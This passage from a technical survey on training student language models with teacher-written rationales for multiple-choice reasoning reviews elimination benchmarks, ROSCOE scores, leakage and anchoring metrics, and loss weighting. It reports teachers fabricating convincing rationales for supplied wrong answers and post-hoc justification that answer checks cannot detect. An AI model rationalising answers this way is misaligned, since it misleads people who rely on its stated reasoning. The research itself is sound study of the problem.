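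These are the scores, in percent:

| | ReClor question | Why the right option is right | Why a wrong option is wrong | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.5 | 93.0 | 78.9 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA 2 70B, five examples | 80.3 | 90.0 | 49.4 | 17.7 |
| InstructGPT, five examples | 71.8 | 88.4 | 57.1 | 18.2 |
| Flan-UL2, no examples | 56.2 | 84.5 | 59.1 | 14.7 |
| UnifiedQA-v2 3B, no examples | 45.5 | 71.6 | 39.4 | 5.7 |
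| UnifiedQA-v2 3B, fine-tuned on ReClor | 66.8 | 21.8 | 26.6 | 1.4 |

"All correct" is the share of ReClor questions for which the main question and all its subquestions were answered correctly. Guessing would score about 25% in each of the other columns.

The best model was almost as good as people at recognising why the right option is right, but scored about 20 points lower than they did at recognising why the wrong options are wrong. People also found the wrong options harder. The human scores are somewhat inflated, because they are based on the majority vote of three workers, on subquestions that other workers had already shown to be answerable.

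LLaMA 2 70B did only slightly better on subquestions about wrong options when it had answered the main ReClor question correctly. It got 50.5% of them right in those cases, compared with 49.4% overall. If teacher models behave the same way, keeping only the rationales that reach the correct answer won't remove many faulty reasons for ruling out the other options.

The two UnifiedQA rows show that training a small question-answering model on labels alone raised its score on ReClor questions by 21 points but lowered its scores on both kinds of subquestion to about the level of guessing. Kawabata and Sugawara suspect that the model had learned to rely on superficial features of the options.

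Negation in the subquestions can't be the whole explanation for the low scores on wrong options. It can make those subquestions awkward to read, as in one that asks for evidence that an argument does *not* make the mistake of confusing probability with certainty. But Kawabata and Sugawara also tested InstructGPT without the subquestions. They gave it the passage, the main question, one option and the four reasons, and it had to choose the reason that went with the option. It succeeded for 89.7% of the right options and only 31.5% of the wrong ones.

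A model that always chose the reason for the right answer, whichever option it was asked about, would score 100% on questions about the right answer and 0% on questions about the wrong options. If InstructGPT tended to do this, the gap between its scores partly reflects that tendency and not just a failure to understand the other reasons.

Without the passage, InstructGPT's accuracy on the ReClor questions fell from 72.2% to 42.5%, but its accuracy on RULE's subquestions stayed at about 70% when the prompt included five sample subquestions. It could apparently match many reasons to options by their wording, so a good score on RULE is weak evidence that a model has checked a reason against the passage.

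When Kawabata and Sugawara added the human-written reason for the right option to the prompt, InstructGPT's accuracy on the main questions rose from 72.2% to 91.4%. Adding the reasons against the wrong options instead lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 66.0%. They conclude that the model can't use such reasons and is confused by them.

The writing instructions may have contributed, since they told workers not to say outright that an option was right or wrong. "Both Trisha and Jerod agree that families are no longer traditional" is a good reason to reject one option, but under the heading "Rationale" a reader could mistake it for support for that option. A training rationale that rejects an option should probably name the option.

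In most of these tests, the model only had to recognise a reason that someone else had written. Kawabata and Sugawara also had InstructGPT write reasons for 50 options. They compared these with the human reasons, without separating right options from wrong, and preferred the human reason in 35 cases. InstructGPT did well when the passage stated the reason explicitly, and struggled when the reason depended on an unstated assumption.

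### Answering by elimination

Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023), in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, had models write their own reasons against wrong options. They used 500 questions from each of four datasets. CommonsenseQA and Social IQa test everyday common sense, while ARC and OpenBookQA test school science, so none of them tests passage-based reading comprehension. They cut each question down to two options, so that choosing the correct one and choosing the incorrect one amount to the same decision, and asked the model for one or the other.

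Each prompt contained ten examples, and the models answered both with and without written reasoning. The reasoning in the examples never discussed the other option, which was meant to stop a model from working out the right answer and then naming the other one.

All seven models did worse on every dataset when asked for the incorrect option, although a few of the differences were too small to be statistically significant. These are the results for GPT-3.5 with written reasoning, in percent:

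| Dataset | Asked for the correct option | Asked for the incorrect option | Same decision both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 93.7 | 85.3 | 86.0 |
| Social IQa | 86.5 | 74.8 | 76.2 |
| ARC | 94.8 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 91.1 | 85.3 | 81.4 |

Random variation explains little of the disagreement, because GPT-3.5 made the same decision 95% to 98% of the time when given the correct-option prompt twice. Small models did much worse. LLaMA 2 13B, answering CommonsenseQA without written reasoning, found the incorrect option only 26.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, evidently because it named the correct option in most cases.

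Writing out the reasoning did not reliably help models identify wrong options. It helped GPT-3.5 on two of the four datasets and never helped the Falcon models. Falcon 180B found the incorrect CommonsenseQA option 91.2% of the time without an explanation but only 78.6% when it had to explain first, so a model can be good at spotting wrong options even if it explains them badly.

Balepur and colleagues read 50 rationales from failed eliminations by the three largest models. Most of the rationales either contained a reasoning error or failed to argue against the chosen option, often by defending it. One question asked what to call someone who isn't clever, bright or competent. The model correctly explained that "stupid" describes such a person, but then concluded that "stupid" was the incorrect answer. A teacher that is told which options are wrong should make this mistake less often.

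Knowing the label would help less with invented reasons. In another question, Miss Grady takes a stick from Bob and puts it where he can't get to it. The model rejected the right answer, "desk drawer", because Bob could easily get into the drawer, though the question doesn't say so. If a model can invent a plausible reason against the right option, it can presumably also invent a bad one against a wrong option, and knowing the label wouldn't reveal that mistake.

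Errors also added up when the models had to eliminate options one at a time. With written reasoning, LLaMA 2 70B answered 78.2% of five-option CommonsenseQA questions correctly. When it first eliminated three options and then chose between the remaining two, it answered 66.2% correctly.

The test is harder than a teacher's job in one respect, because a training rationale can establish the right answer first and then use it to reject the others. Balepur and colleagues point out that it is difficult to explain why 2 + 2 × 2 is not 4 without working out that it is 6. They left mathematics out for this reason, but the same problem could arise elsewhere.

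Balepur and colleagues speculate that, during their initial training, models see many explanations of why an answer is right and far fewer of why one is wrong. They suggest fine-tuning on examples of eliminating wrong options as a remedy.

### Newer models

The models in these two studies date from 2023 or earlier. The 2025 review *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* cites both studies as evidence that models explain their answers poorly and calls for tests that score explanations directly. But most of the newer evidence comes from tests that score only which options a model rejects.

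*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) covers 31 models, the newest from December 2025. Each model had to list the options that it considered wrong. It scored the share of wrong options on its list, or zero if the list included the right one. These are some of the results on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects:

| Model | Accuracy when choosing the right option (%) | Elimination score (%) |
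|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5 | 93.8 | 92.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 90.3 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 86.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 53.7 |

The gap has nearly closed for the strongest models but remains wide for many others. It is 13 points for the Instruct version of Qwen and under 3 for the Thinking version, which suggests that reasoning before answering helps. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because elimination earns partial credit and a model loses points for rejecting too few options, as the Llama models in particular tended to do.

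Similar averages can also hide disagreement on individual questions. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked small open models for either the correct options or the incorrect ones. On part of MMLU, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 65.5% one way and 65.4% the other. But of the questions it got right at least one way, it got only 75% right both ways, so it was right one way and wrong the other on about 18% of all questions.

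Some of this may still come from negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that even recent commercial models have trouble with questions such as "What is *not* the capital of Spain?"

Good results on MMLU may not carry over to reading comprehension. In a knowledge test, a wrong option is often false in itself, so a model can reject it without seeing the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) describes models doing this when given only the options. One model rejected an option because rabbits eat plants, not mice. In reading comprehension, a wrong option may well be true, as C may be in the library question.

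All these tests measure an ability that a teacher uses to write eliminations, but they do not measure how many eliminations in a given dataset are bad. That number also depends on whether the prompt asked for eliminations, whether the teacher saw the label and what the developers filtered out. For example, a teacher with a poor score may add no bad eliminations because it writes none, and one with an excellent score may still reject every option with "not mentioned in the passage".

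Finding the rate requires examining the rationales themselves. CREST, a filtering method described later, comes closer to this by using follow-up questions about each option. Kawabata and Sugawara (2024) looked at whole rationales in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* and found that only 19% of model solutions with the right answer had valid reasoning. Their questions came from StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no answers and therefore no other options to eliminate.

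### Training on a reason for every option

Wang and colleagues trained student models on rationales that address all four options. The teacher models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, first listed the premises in the passage. They then wrote a short line of reasoning for each option, called a "thought-path", which stated whether the premises supported the option, contradicted it or were irrelevant to it. Finally, they chose an answer. When a teacher chose wrongly, Wang and colleagues sometimes gave it the correct answer and had it revise the rationale.

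They also created counterfactual passages that make a formerly wrong option correct. GPT-4 replaced the premises behind the old answer with new ones that supported the new answer, then wrote a passage around them. To make A the answer to the library question, it might write that loans on other days fell and that staff recognised most of the evening borrowers. GPT-4 then answered the new question, and Wang and colleagues used its answer to filter out faulty items. This gave them 5,075 extra items for ReClor and 13,477 for LogiQA 2.0, a larger, revised version of LogiQA.

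The contrastive part of the training compares thought-paths across the two passages. In the library example, A and B swap places, while C and D are wrong both times. The student's reasoning about C should therefore stay much the same, and its reasoning about A should change. For an option *u* whose status is unchanged and an option *f* whose status flips, the loss is

−log σ( [sim(*u*, *u*′) − sim(*f*, *f*′)] / τ ),

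where *u* and *f* stand for the thought-paths with the original passage, and *u*′ and *f*′ for those with the altered one. Sim is the cosine similarity between two paths, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts. If both pairs are equally similar, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls towards zero as the paths for *u* become more alike than those for *f*. Wang and colleagues average this over the four combinations of C or D with A or B and add the ordinary training loss.

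They then removed the components one by one. The table shows the results in reverse, from the simplest version to the full method, with accuracy in percent on ReClor and then on LogiQA 2.0:

| Training | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No analysis of wrong options | 50.3 / 44.5 | 64.0 / 53.1 | 64.8 / 55.2 |
| Analysis of wrong options added | 52.2 / 45.5 | 66.1 / 54.8 | 67.4 / 57.0 |
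| Counterfactual passages added | 56.7 / 48.6 | 69.3 / 57.1 | 69.6 / 58.6 |
| Contrastive loss added | 58.6 / 49.8 | 71.0 / 58.8 | 71.2 / 60.3 |

The three components together added 6 to 8 points on ReClor and 5 to 6 on LogiQA 2.0. Analysing the wrong options accounts for about 2 to 2.5 points of the gain on ReClor and 1 to 2 on LogiQA 2.0. Two points on ReClor's test set is 20 questions, so any one of these differences could be due to chance, but all six are gains. The counterfactual passages helped LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3 more than analysing the wrong options did, but they also more than doubled the number of training items, so some of that gain may come from having more data.

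If eliminations teach a student model to compare options properly, they should help most on ReClor's hard test questions, which exclude those that models could answer from the options alone. Mistral gained 4.6 points on the hard questions and 2.7 on the easy ones. LLaMA 3 also gained more on the hard questions, but the difference was smaller. LLaMA 2 showed the opposite pattern.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate their rationales against those of LogiCoT, an earlier dataset that explains only the right option. Their rationales scored much higher for completeness (4.46 out of 5 against 3.38) and about the same for factual accuracy (4.86 against 4.80). Their experiments compare student models trained with and without eliminations, so they don't show how much the quality of the eliminations matters. Better reasons might have produced a larger gain, or the models might have benefited mainly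 from having to consider every option before answering.

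## Automatic measures of quality and of dependence on the answer

Reading all 1.84 million rationales in the CoT Collection would take one person decades, so Kim and colleagues assessed their quality with ROSCOE, a set of automatic scores developed by Golovneva and colleagues. Codex's rationales scored about as well as those written by people. But many of the scores measure how closely sentences resemble one another, which is a poor test of whether a rationale justifies one option over the others. Newer measures instead estimate how much the teacher relied on the answer it was given.

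### What ROSCOE measures

Most ROSCOE scores use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent sentences, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. The cosine between two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the sentences have little in common. Each step of a rationale, *h*ᵢ, gets an alignment value based on the source sentence, *s*ⱼ, that it most resembles:

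alignment(*h*ᵢ) = [1 + maxⱼ cos(*h*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)] / 2.

Golovneva and colleagues call the average over all steps "faithfulness", which is yet another sense of the word. A step can closely resemble the source and still contradict it. For example, the flawed library rationale claims that loans on the other days fell, which would probably score well because the passage has a similar clause saying that loans on other days did not change.

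Two other scores do test for contradiction. One compares every pair of steps, and the other compares every step with every source sentence. In both, a classifier estimates the probability that one sentence contradicts the other, and the score is 1 minus the highest probability. The remaining scores measure properties such as repetition, grammar and perplexity, which is roughly how hard the text is for another language model to predict.

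A rationale can score well on all of these measures and still be wrong. In one example from Golovneva and colleagues, Shelley is visiting "that city with that famous market where they throw the fish" and goes home on Tuesday. The question is whether she is likely to be near the Pacific this weekend. The market is evidently Pike Place in Seattle, but GPT-3 wrote that the market could be anywhere in the world and answered no. Its steps stay close to the passage and don't contradict it.

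### Scores for the CoT Collection

Kim and colleagues compared the collection with rationales that people had written. These are some of the 13 scores, and higher is better in every row:

| Score | People | CoT Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (resemblance to the source) | 0.884 | 0.891 |
| No contradiction between steps | 0.776 | 0.781 |
| No contradiction with the source | 0.486 | 0.469 |
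| Little repetition between steps | 0.245 | 0.291 |
| Grammar | 0.888 | 0.872 |
| Predictability (inverse perplexity) | 0.048 | 0.026 |

They concluded that the machine rationales were faithful, informative and logical, even compared with human ones. They suspect that the lower predictability comes from the variety of text formats in the collection.

Matching these people is a modest achievement because their rationales came from the same exercise as the demonstrations, one of which confuses the foxes with the chickens. The faithfulness scale also makes differences look small, since a step with a cosine of 0 still scores 0.5. On the original cosine scale, the two averages are about 0.77 and 0.78.

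The scores for contradiction with the source are hard to trust. Even for the human rationales, the highest contradiction probability averaged more than 0.5, and people probably did not contradict the source that often. False alarms are a more plausible explanation, because a long passage has many sentence pairs and one bad estimate is enough to lower the score. If the source text includes the answer options, a sound rationale should contradict the wrong ones, so correctly eliminating them could also lower its score.

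The 13 scores do not include ROSCOE's measure of missing steps, although missing steps were the most common error in the Cosmos QA audit. That measure compares a rationale with a reference written in advance, and developers who need a teacher to write rationales rarely have such a reference.

Golovneva and colleagues tested the scores against their expert annotations using Somers' *D*. For a pair of rationales, one with a given error and one without, *D* is the probability that the score ranks them correctly minus the probability that it ranks them the wrong way round. The best result on Cosmos QA was 0.66, for the error type that was easiest to detect, so the score ranked about 83% of those pairs correctly if there were no ties. The best result for the contradiction scores was 0.44, or about 72% of pairs. ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap, reached −0.44, meaning that it tended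 to rank the faulty rationale higher.

The scores did much better on errors that the researchers had inserted, with correlations above 0.9 on most datasets. But no single cutoff worked for all of them, since one that detected repetition in one dataset would have flagged almost every rationale in another, including unaltered ones. The CoT Collection covers 1,060 tasks, so a developer could not simply discard every rationale below a fixed score.

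The scores would probably miss the wrong letter in the triple-loop rationale, where Codex explained option D but attributed the explanation to A. Only one letter in 46 words is wrong, and correcting it would hardly change the embeddings. The contradiction classifier compares two sentences at a time, but recognising this error takes three: the explanation, the sentence that names A, and the line in the question that gives option A. Replacing each letter with the option's text before scoring might help. Filters based on follow-up questions, described later, test the link between reasons and options more directly.

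### Answer leakage

Another way to score a rationale is to measure how much it helps a model predict the label. The model answers each question with and without the rationale, and the rationale gets credit for any improvement. But "The answer is B" would get full credit without explaining anything. When a rationale helps only because it states the label, the problem is called answer leakage.

A measure called leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) corrects for this with an extra test. A model sees the rationale without the passage or the question and tries to identify the answer. If it succeeds, the rationale counts as leaking. The measure then gives equal weight to the two groups:

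LAS = ½ × (gain from leaking rationales + gain from non-leaking rationales).

Suppose 80 of 100 rationales leak and raise accuracy from 60% to 100%, while the other 20 lower it from 60% to 50%. The average gain is 30 points, but LAS is (40 − 10)/2, or 15 points.

The correction fits multiple choice imperfectly. Rationales normally end by naming an option, so nearly all of them would leak, and half of the result would depend on the few that did not. Deleting the last sentence would only partly solve this, because earlier sentences can also reveal the answer. The sound library rationale, for example, contains the sentence "The later closing time has therefore brought in new borrowers", which almost repeats option B. An argument has to reach its conclusion, so stating it can't by itself count as a fault.

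### Three measures of anchoring

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much seeing the answer influences the text a teacher model writes. They call this influence anchoring. They worry about it because a student model has to reason without the answer, and such text may teach it habits that work only when the answer is known. Let *Q* be the question, *A* the answer and *R* the rationale.

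Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the rationale. It leaves out common function words and any word that is already in the question:

lexical anchoring = Σ idf(*w*) · min(tf_R(*w*), tf_A(*w*)) / Σ idf(*w*) · tf_A(*w*).

The sums run over the remaining words *w* of the answer. tf_R and tf_A count how often a word occurs in the rationale and in the answer, and idf gives more weight to rarer words. If no words remain, the score is defined as zero. This would happen with every ordinary multiple-choice question, because the question includes the options and so contains every word of the answer. The measure could work only if *Q* left out the options.

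Trajectory anchoring uses entropy, H, which measures uncertainty about the next token. Entropy is 0 when the next token is certain and 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely. The measure is the average drop in entropy when the answer becomes visible:

trajectory anchoring = (1/|*R*|) Σ [H(*r*ₜ | *Q*, *r*₁ … *r*ₜ₋₁) − H(*r*ₜ | *Q*, *A*, *r*₁ … *r*ₜ₋₁)],

where *r*ₜ is the token at position *t*. Suppose that a teacher working on the library question has just written "Option A is". Without the label, "right" and "wrong" might be equally likely, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. With the label, "wrong" is almost certain, so this token contributes a drop of nearly 1 bit. To save computation, Peng and colleagues measured the drop at five points in each rationale.

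Probabilistic anchoring is the share of the answer's surprisal that the rationale removes. Surprisal, S, is the negative base-2 logarithm of a probability, averaged here over the answer's tokens:

probabilistic anchoring = [S(*A* | *Q*) − S(*A* | *Q*, *R*)] / S(*A* | *Q*),

with results below 0 or above 1 set to those limits. If four options are equally likely, the label has a surprisal of 2 bits. A rationale that raises its probability to one half removes 1 bit and scores 0.5. Both library rationales end with "The answer is B", so both would score close to 1, although only one is sound. Peng and colleagues accept that valid reasoning also makes the answer easier to predict, and they treat only a disproportionately high score as a warning sign.

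They also built artificial rationales to check whether the last two measures capture different things. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model Qwen3-8B gave these results:

| Text used as the rationale | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written without the answer | 0 | 0 |
| The same kind of reasoning, with key terms from the answer appended | 70 | 100 |
| The answer with most content words blanked out | 100 | 35 |
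| The answer itself | 100 | 100 |

The second row should ideally have had a much lower trajectory score, so the measures overlap, but they are not interchangeable.

### Telling the teacher to hide the answer

A natural remedy is to show the teacher the answer but tell it not to reveal that answer until the end. Peng and colleagues tested this on 10,000 queries from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote the rationales, and the researchers scored 5,000 per method. The queries were general requests, not reading-comprehension questions, and each "answer" was a full response from another model.

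| Method | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the answer, with stronger wording | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

In the last two columns, 0 is the average for rationales written without the answer. Telling the teacher to hide the answer slightly reduced the overlap in wording but raised trajectory anchoring by about a tenth. Peng and colleagues argue that the teacher has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. They compare this to a person who tries not to think of a white bear and keeps thinking of it, because checking for the thought keeps it active.

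Their measurements can't confirm that explanation, and there is a simpler one. Once a rationale has stated its answer, showing the answer again adds little information, so doing so hardly lowers entropy from then on. If the rationale states its answer later, showing the answer remains informative for longer. Some of the increase might therefore come from the delay rather than from closer tracking of the answer.

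The increase is also fragile. It was only about 2% on Qwen3-8B, and it mostly disappeared under an earlier measure, later abandoned, once Peng and colleagues recalibrated the scores. They also had two models rate how strongly 500 rationales depended on the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the dependence slightly higher when the teacher had to hide the answer, while GPT-5.4 rated it slightly lower. Hiding the answer clearly didn't solve the problem, but the evidence that it made it worse is weaker.

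### Writing a skeleton first

Peng and colleagues propose having the teacher plan the rationale before writing it. The plan, or skeleton, is a list of steps with tags such as "retrieval", "inference", "evaluation" and "backtrack". Each step describes an operation without giving its result, as in "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The teacher then writes the full rationale from the skeleton. The teacher is given the answer at both stages.

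For the library question, a skeleton might tell the teacher to retrieve the changes in loans, retrieve what evening borrowers told staff, infer what explains both, and evaluate each remaining option against the passage. None of these steps mentions B, and the last requires the teacher to eliminate options.

This method lowered all three anchoring scores. Teachers sometimes omitted tags or put results into the skeleton, so the researchers also fine-tuned a teacher to follow the format and trained students on its rationales. This version, which they call distilled, beat the two methods of hiding the answer on every benchmark they report, by up to about 10 points.

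The largest gains came on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition on which training had greatly lowered scores. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% before training, 33.3% after training on ordinary answer-shown rationales and 44.2% after training on the distilled skeleton rationales. Peng and colleagues note that the training data contained little comparable mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, the corresponding scores were 58.1%, 49.5% and 56.6%.

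Another comparison suggests that seeing the answer does not in itself make rationales better for training. The researchers trained student models on 16,000 queries and tested them on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests. Students trained on ordinary rationales written with the answer shown scored 44.0, while those trained on reasoning written without it scored 45.2. The skeleton method raised the score to 48.2, and the distilled version raised it to 55.1.

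Lower anchoring may not have caused these gains, because the skeleton also changed how the rationales were organised. The results for hiding the answer also don't fit a simple link between lower anchoring and better students. Rationales written under the more strongly worded instruction had the highest trajectory anchoring, yet students trained on them beat those trained on unrestricted rationales in 10 of 12 comparisons on three of the four main benchmarks. On the fourth, which tests multi-turn conversations, all four students did worse.

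### Giving the teacher a wrong answer

A more direct test of dependence is to give the teacher a wrong answer and see whether it argues for that answer. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *One Student, Many Teachers*, tried this with multiple-choice questions in science and biology, none of which were reading comprehension. They replaced the correct answer in the teacher's prompt with a random wrong one, let the teacher write a full rationale, and counted how often the rationale ended in that wrong answer.

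| Teacher | Science (44 questions) | Biology (40 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the supplied answer | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| Expected by chance | 13.3% | 14.0% |
| Has no answer in its prompt | 15.9% | 12.5% |

The last row is only a check on the method, since a teacher can't follow an answer it isn't given. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 59.1% runs from roughly 44% to 72%, but even the lower end is far above chance.

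In one example, the teacher was given A as the answer when the correct answer was C. It explained why A was right and then ruled out the other three options, including C. Shi and colleagues saw something similar when they gave Hunyuan-turbo the wrong label for the two questions about the word "lily".

These rates may not apply to stronger teachers. The teacher here was evidently Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which on its own answered only 29.3% of the science questions and 32.0% of the biology questions correctly, not much better than guessing. A model that can't answer a question has little basis for rejecting the answer it is given. A teacher that can work out the answer might detect the conflict, or it might write a more convincing rationale for the wrong option.

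The test also doesn't show how good the rationales are when the label is right, because then there is real evidence to find. It is most relevant to mislabelled questions. If a teacher justifies wrong labels this often, many of these questions will get a rationale that supports the wrong answer, and an answer-match filter will keep it. The same test would be easy to run on reading comprehension. In the library example, a developer could give the teacher A as the correct answer and check whether its rationale includes the claim that regular borrowers changed their habits.

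### Why a right answer can't show where a rationale came from

In answer-shown generation, the rationale comes after the answer by design. When the answer is hidden, developers keep the rationales that reach the correct answer, usually hoping that the reasoning produced it. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Observation to Intervention* that this filter can't distinguish rationales that produced the answer from those that came after it.

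Let *X* be the question, *R* the rationale and *Y* the answer. If the reasoning leads to the answer, the probability of seeing all three together is

P(*X*) · P(*R* | *X*) · P(*Y* | *R*).

If the model settles on an answer first and justifies it afterwards, the probability is

P(*X*) · P(*Y* | *X*) · P(*R* | *X*, *Y*).

Any joint distribution of three variables can be written in the second form, by the chain rule of probability. A model that justifies its answers afterwards could therefore produce the same combinations of questions, rationales and answers, at the same rates, as a model that reasons its way to its answers. Checking whether *Y* is right cannot distinguish the two models.

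The equivalence doesn't hold in the other direction. If the answer depends on the question only through the rationale, then the question shouldn't help predict the answer once the rationale is known. Data could disprove this, but an answer-match filter doesn't test it. Changing a step of the rationale, as in the faithfulness test Nwadike and colleagues describe, would be more informative.

This argument is about faithfulness, so it doesn't show that rationales written after the answer are bad training data. Their reasoning may be sound, although a right answer is weak evidence of that too, as Ho and colleagues found with date problems.

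As a partial remedy, Ye and colleagues test whether the reasoning transfers to similar problems. They use a model to turn the rationale into a short program, then swap in the details of a similar problem while keeping the program's logic. In most of their experiments, a rationale passes if its program gives the right answer to three such problems. For Llama-3-8B, the share of mathematics problems with an acceptable rationale fell from 86% under answer matching to 52% under this test. On questions from DROP, which ask for counting, sorting or dates based on a passage, it fell from 63% to 27%.

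They used the surviving rationales as examples in prompts, not for fine-tuning. DROP is the closest of their benchmarks to this report's task, though its questions have no options. Llama's score on DROP rose from 75.0 to 80.9, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 72.7 to 80.5. Most of Qwen's improvement came from including the programs in the examples. The transfer test added 2.9 points for Llama and 1.3 for Qwen, compared with using examples that had programs but had passed only an answer check.

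The test would be harder to use for multiple-choice reading comprehension, because each passage would need several others with the same logical structure. Ye and colleagues ran short of similar problems even in school mathematics, where requiring eight matches instead of three cut the usable examples from 3,913 to 1,387. They adapted the method to common-sense questions by letting a model answer the steps a program can't compute, and accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 80.3% to 82.6%.

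Passing the test wouldn't prove that a rationale is sound. A rationale could pass by using a shortcut, such as choosing the most modestly worded option, that works on a whole group of similar exam questions. The model that writes the program might also silently correct a mistake in the rationale, and the faulty rationale would then pass.

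## Training with rationales compared with training on answers alone

None of these measures shows whether a student model learns anything useful from a rationale. A direct test is to train one student on rationales and another on labels alone, then compare their scores on the same questions. When Shi and colleagues did this with their Chinese rationales, students trained on rationales in the usual ways scored lower than those trained on labels alone, in one case by 21 points.

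### Four sizes of student

The rationales cover 34 datasets, which Shi and colleagues sorted into 11 kinds of task. The students were Qwen1.5 chat models with 0.5, 1.8, 7 and 32 billion parameters. For each of five kinds of task, the researchers trained separate students in each format and averaged three runs.

The names of two of the tasks are misleading. "Reading Comprehension" contains no multiple-choice questions. In its three datasets the student copies an answer out of the passage and gets partial credit for overlapping words. The 7B student scored 87.46 there after label-only training and 84.87 after rationale-first training. "Reading Comprehension with Common Sense" is multiple choice throughout and combines C3, LogiQA and LogiQA 2.0. These are the results on it, in percent:

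| Training | At test time | 0.5B | 1.8B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answers directly | 40.11 | 46.03 | 67.32 | 84.21 |
| Label-only | Answers directly | 56.61 | 68.79 | 89.45 | 94.40 |
| Rationale-first | Reasons first | 41.28 | 51.88 | 68.33 | 85.63 |
| Answer-first | Answers directly | 50.57 | 60.20 | 77.32 | 90.70 |
| Separate outputs, shared loss | Answers directly | 51.03 | 62.99 | 82.85 | 92.86 |
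| Separate outputs, shared loss | Reasons first | 41.33 | 51.70 | 72.07 | 94.67 |
| Separate outputs, separate losses | Answers directly | 62.78 | 77.41 | 90.17 | 94.67 |
| Separate outputs, separate losses | Reasons first | 43.89 | 57.18 | 74.45 | 89.06 |

Rationale-first training left the 7B student only one point above the untrained model, while label-only training added 22 points. Answer-first students did better than rationale-first students at every size, but still worse than label-only students. Wadhwa and colleagues also found that answer-first training worked better than rationale-first training.

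Much of the drop in scores happens at test time. The last two rows describe the same students with the same weights, but the 7B student scored almost 16 points lower when it wrote a rationale before answering, and the 32B student scored under 6 points lower. However, the 32B student trained with a shared loss scored higher when it reasoned first, and slightly higher than with label-only training. That score is well above the neighbouring scores and matches another entry in the same column to two decimal places, so it may be a copying error.

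### Suspiciously good label-only scores

LogiQA should be hard for a 7B model from this generation. Even if the label-only student had answered every C3 question correctly, it would have needed to average 84% on the two LogiQA sets to reach 89.45 overall. Wang and colleagues' best student, also a 7B model, scored 60.3% on the English version of LogiQA 2.0.

Shi and colleagues' label cleaning probably explains some of the difference. It dropped questions when the three models' vote disagreed with the label, which may have removed many of the hardest ones.

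Overlap between training and test questions could also contribute to the 21-point gap. LogiQA 2.0 extends LogiQA, and each student trained on both. Shi and colleagues describe removing duplicates within each dataset but not between datasets. If some LogiQA test questions also appear in the LogiQA 2.0 training set, or the reverse, a label-only student could reproduce a memorized answer letter immediately, while a rationale-first student would have to generate several hundred tokens of reasoning first. The gap might then be much smaller on a split without overlapping questions.

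A model trained only on labels can also reach high accuracy despite poor understanding, as Kawabata and Sugawara found when they tested a small model trained on ReClor.

### The weight of a single letter

Shi and colleagues attribute part of the result to the training loss. When a 100-token rationale is followed by a one-token answer, averaging the loss over all 101 tokens gives the answer a weight of 1/101, or about 1%.

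Suppose that the rationale tokens have an average loss of 0.5 and the answer token has a loss of 2. The student is then giving the right letter a probability of about 14%, which is worse than guessing among four options. The total loss is

(100 × 0.5 + 1 × 2) / 101 ≈ 0.515.

If the student learned to give the right letter with certainty and changed nothing else, the loss would fall by only about 4%, to 0.495. Making the rationale's wording slightly more predictable could reduce the loss just as much.

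The remedy is to average the two parts separately and then add them. The student gets two training items for each question, one asking for the label and one for the rationale. For a label of *m* tokens and a rationale of *n* tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/*m*) Σ log *p*(*y*ⱼ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ⱼ₋₁) − (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*r*ₖ | *x*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₖ₋₁).

With the numbers above, the loss starts at 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and falls to 0.5 once the student predicts the correct letter with certainty. This 80% drop no longer depends on the length of the rationale.

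This was the only format that beat label-only training on all five tasks at all four sizes. On the multiple-choice questions it added 6 points for the 0.5B student and nearly 9 for the 1.8B student, but less than 1 for the two larger ones. The students trained with a shared loss make a useful control, because they also produced labels and rationales as separate outputs. Separating the losses raised the 7B student from 82.85 to 90.17. (The method also puts both items for a question in the same batch, which might help a little.)

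Shi and colleagues then varied the label weight, where a weight of 1 means training on labels alone. The 7B student scored 88.22 with a weight of 0.25, 90.57 with 0.5, 90.24 with 0.75 and 89.45 with 1. So a label weight of 25%, though far more than 1%, was still too low for this student to match label-only training.

The loss explanation also predicts that longer rationales should do more harm, and they roughly do. These are the 7B student's results on all five tasks:

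| Task | Average rationale length | Label-only minus rationale-first (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting answers from a passage | 222 | 2.6 |
| Stance | 242 | 5.1 |
| Topic | 282 | 3.1 |
| Metaphor and grammar | 312 | 10.5 |
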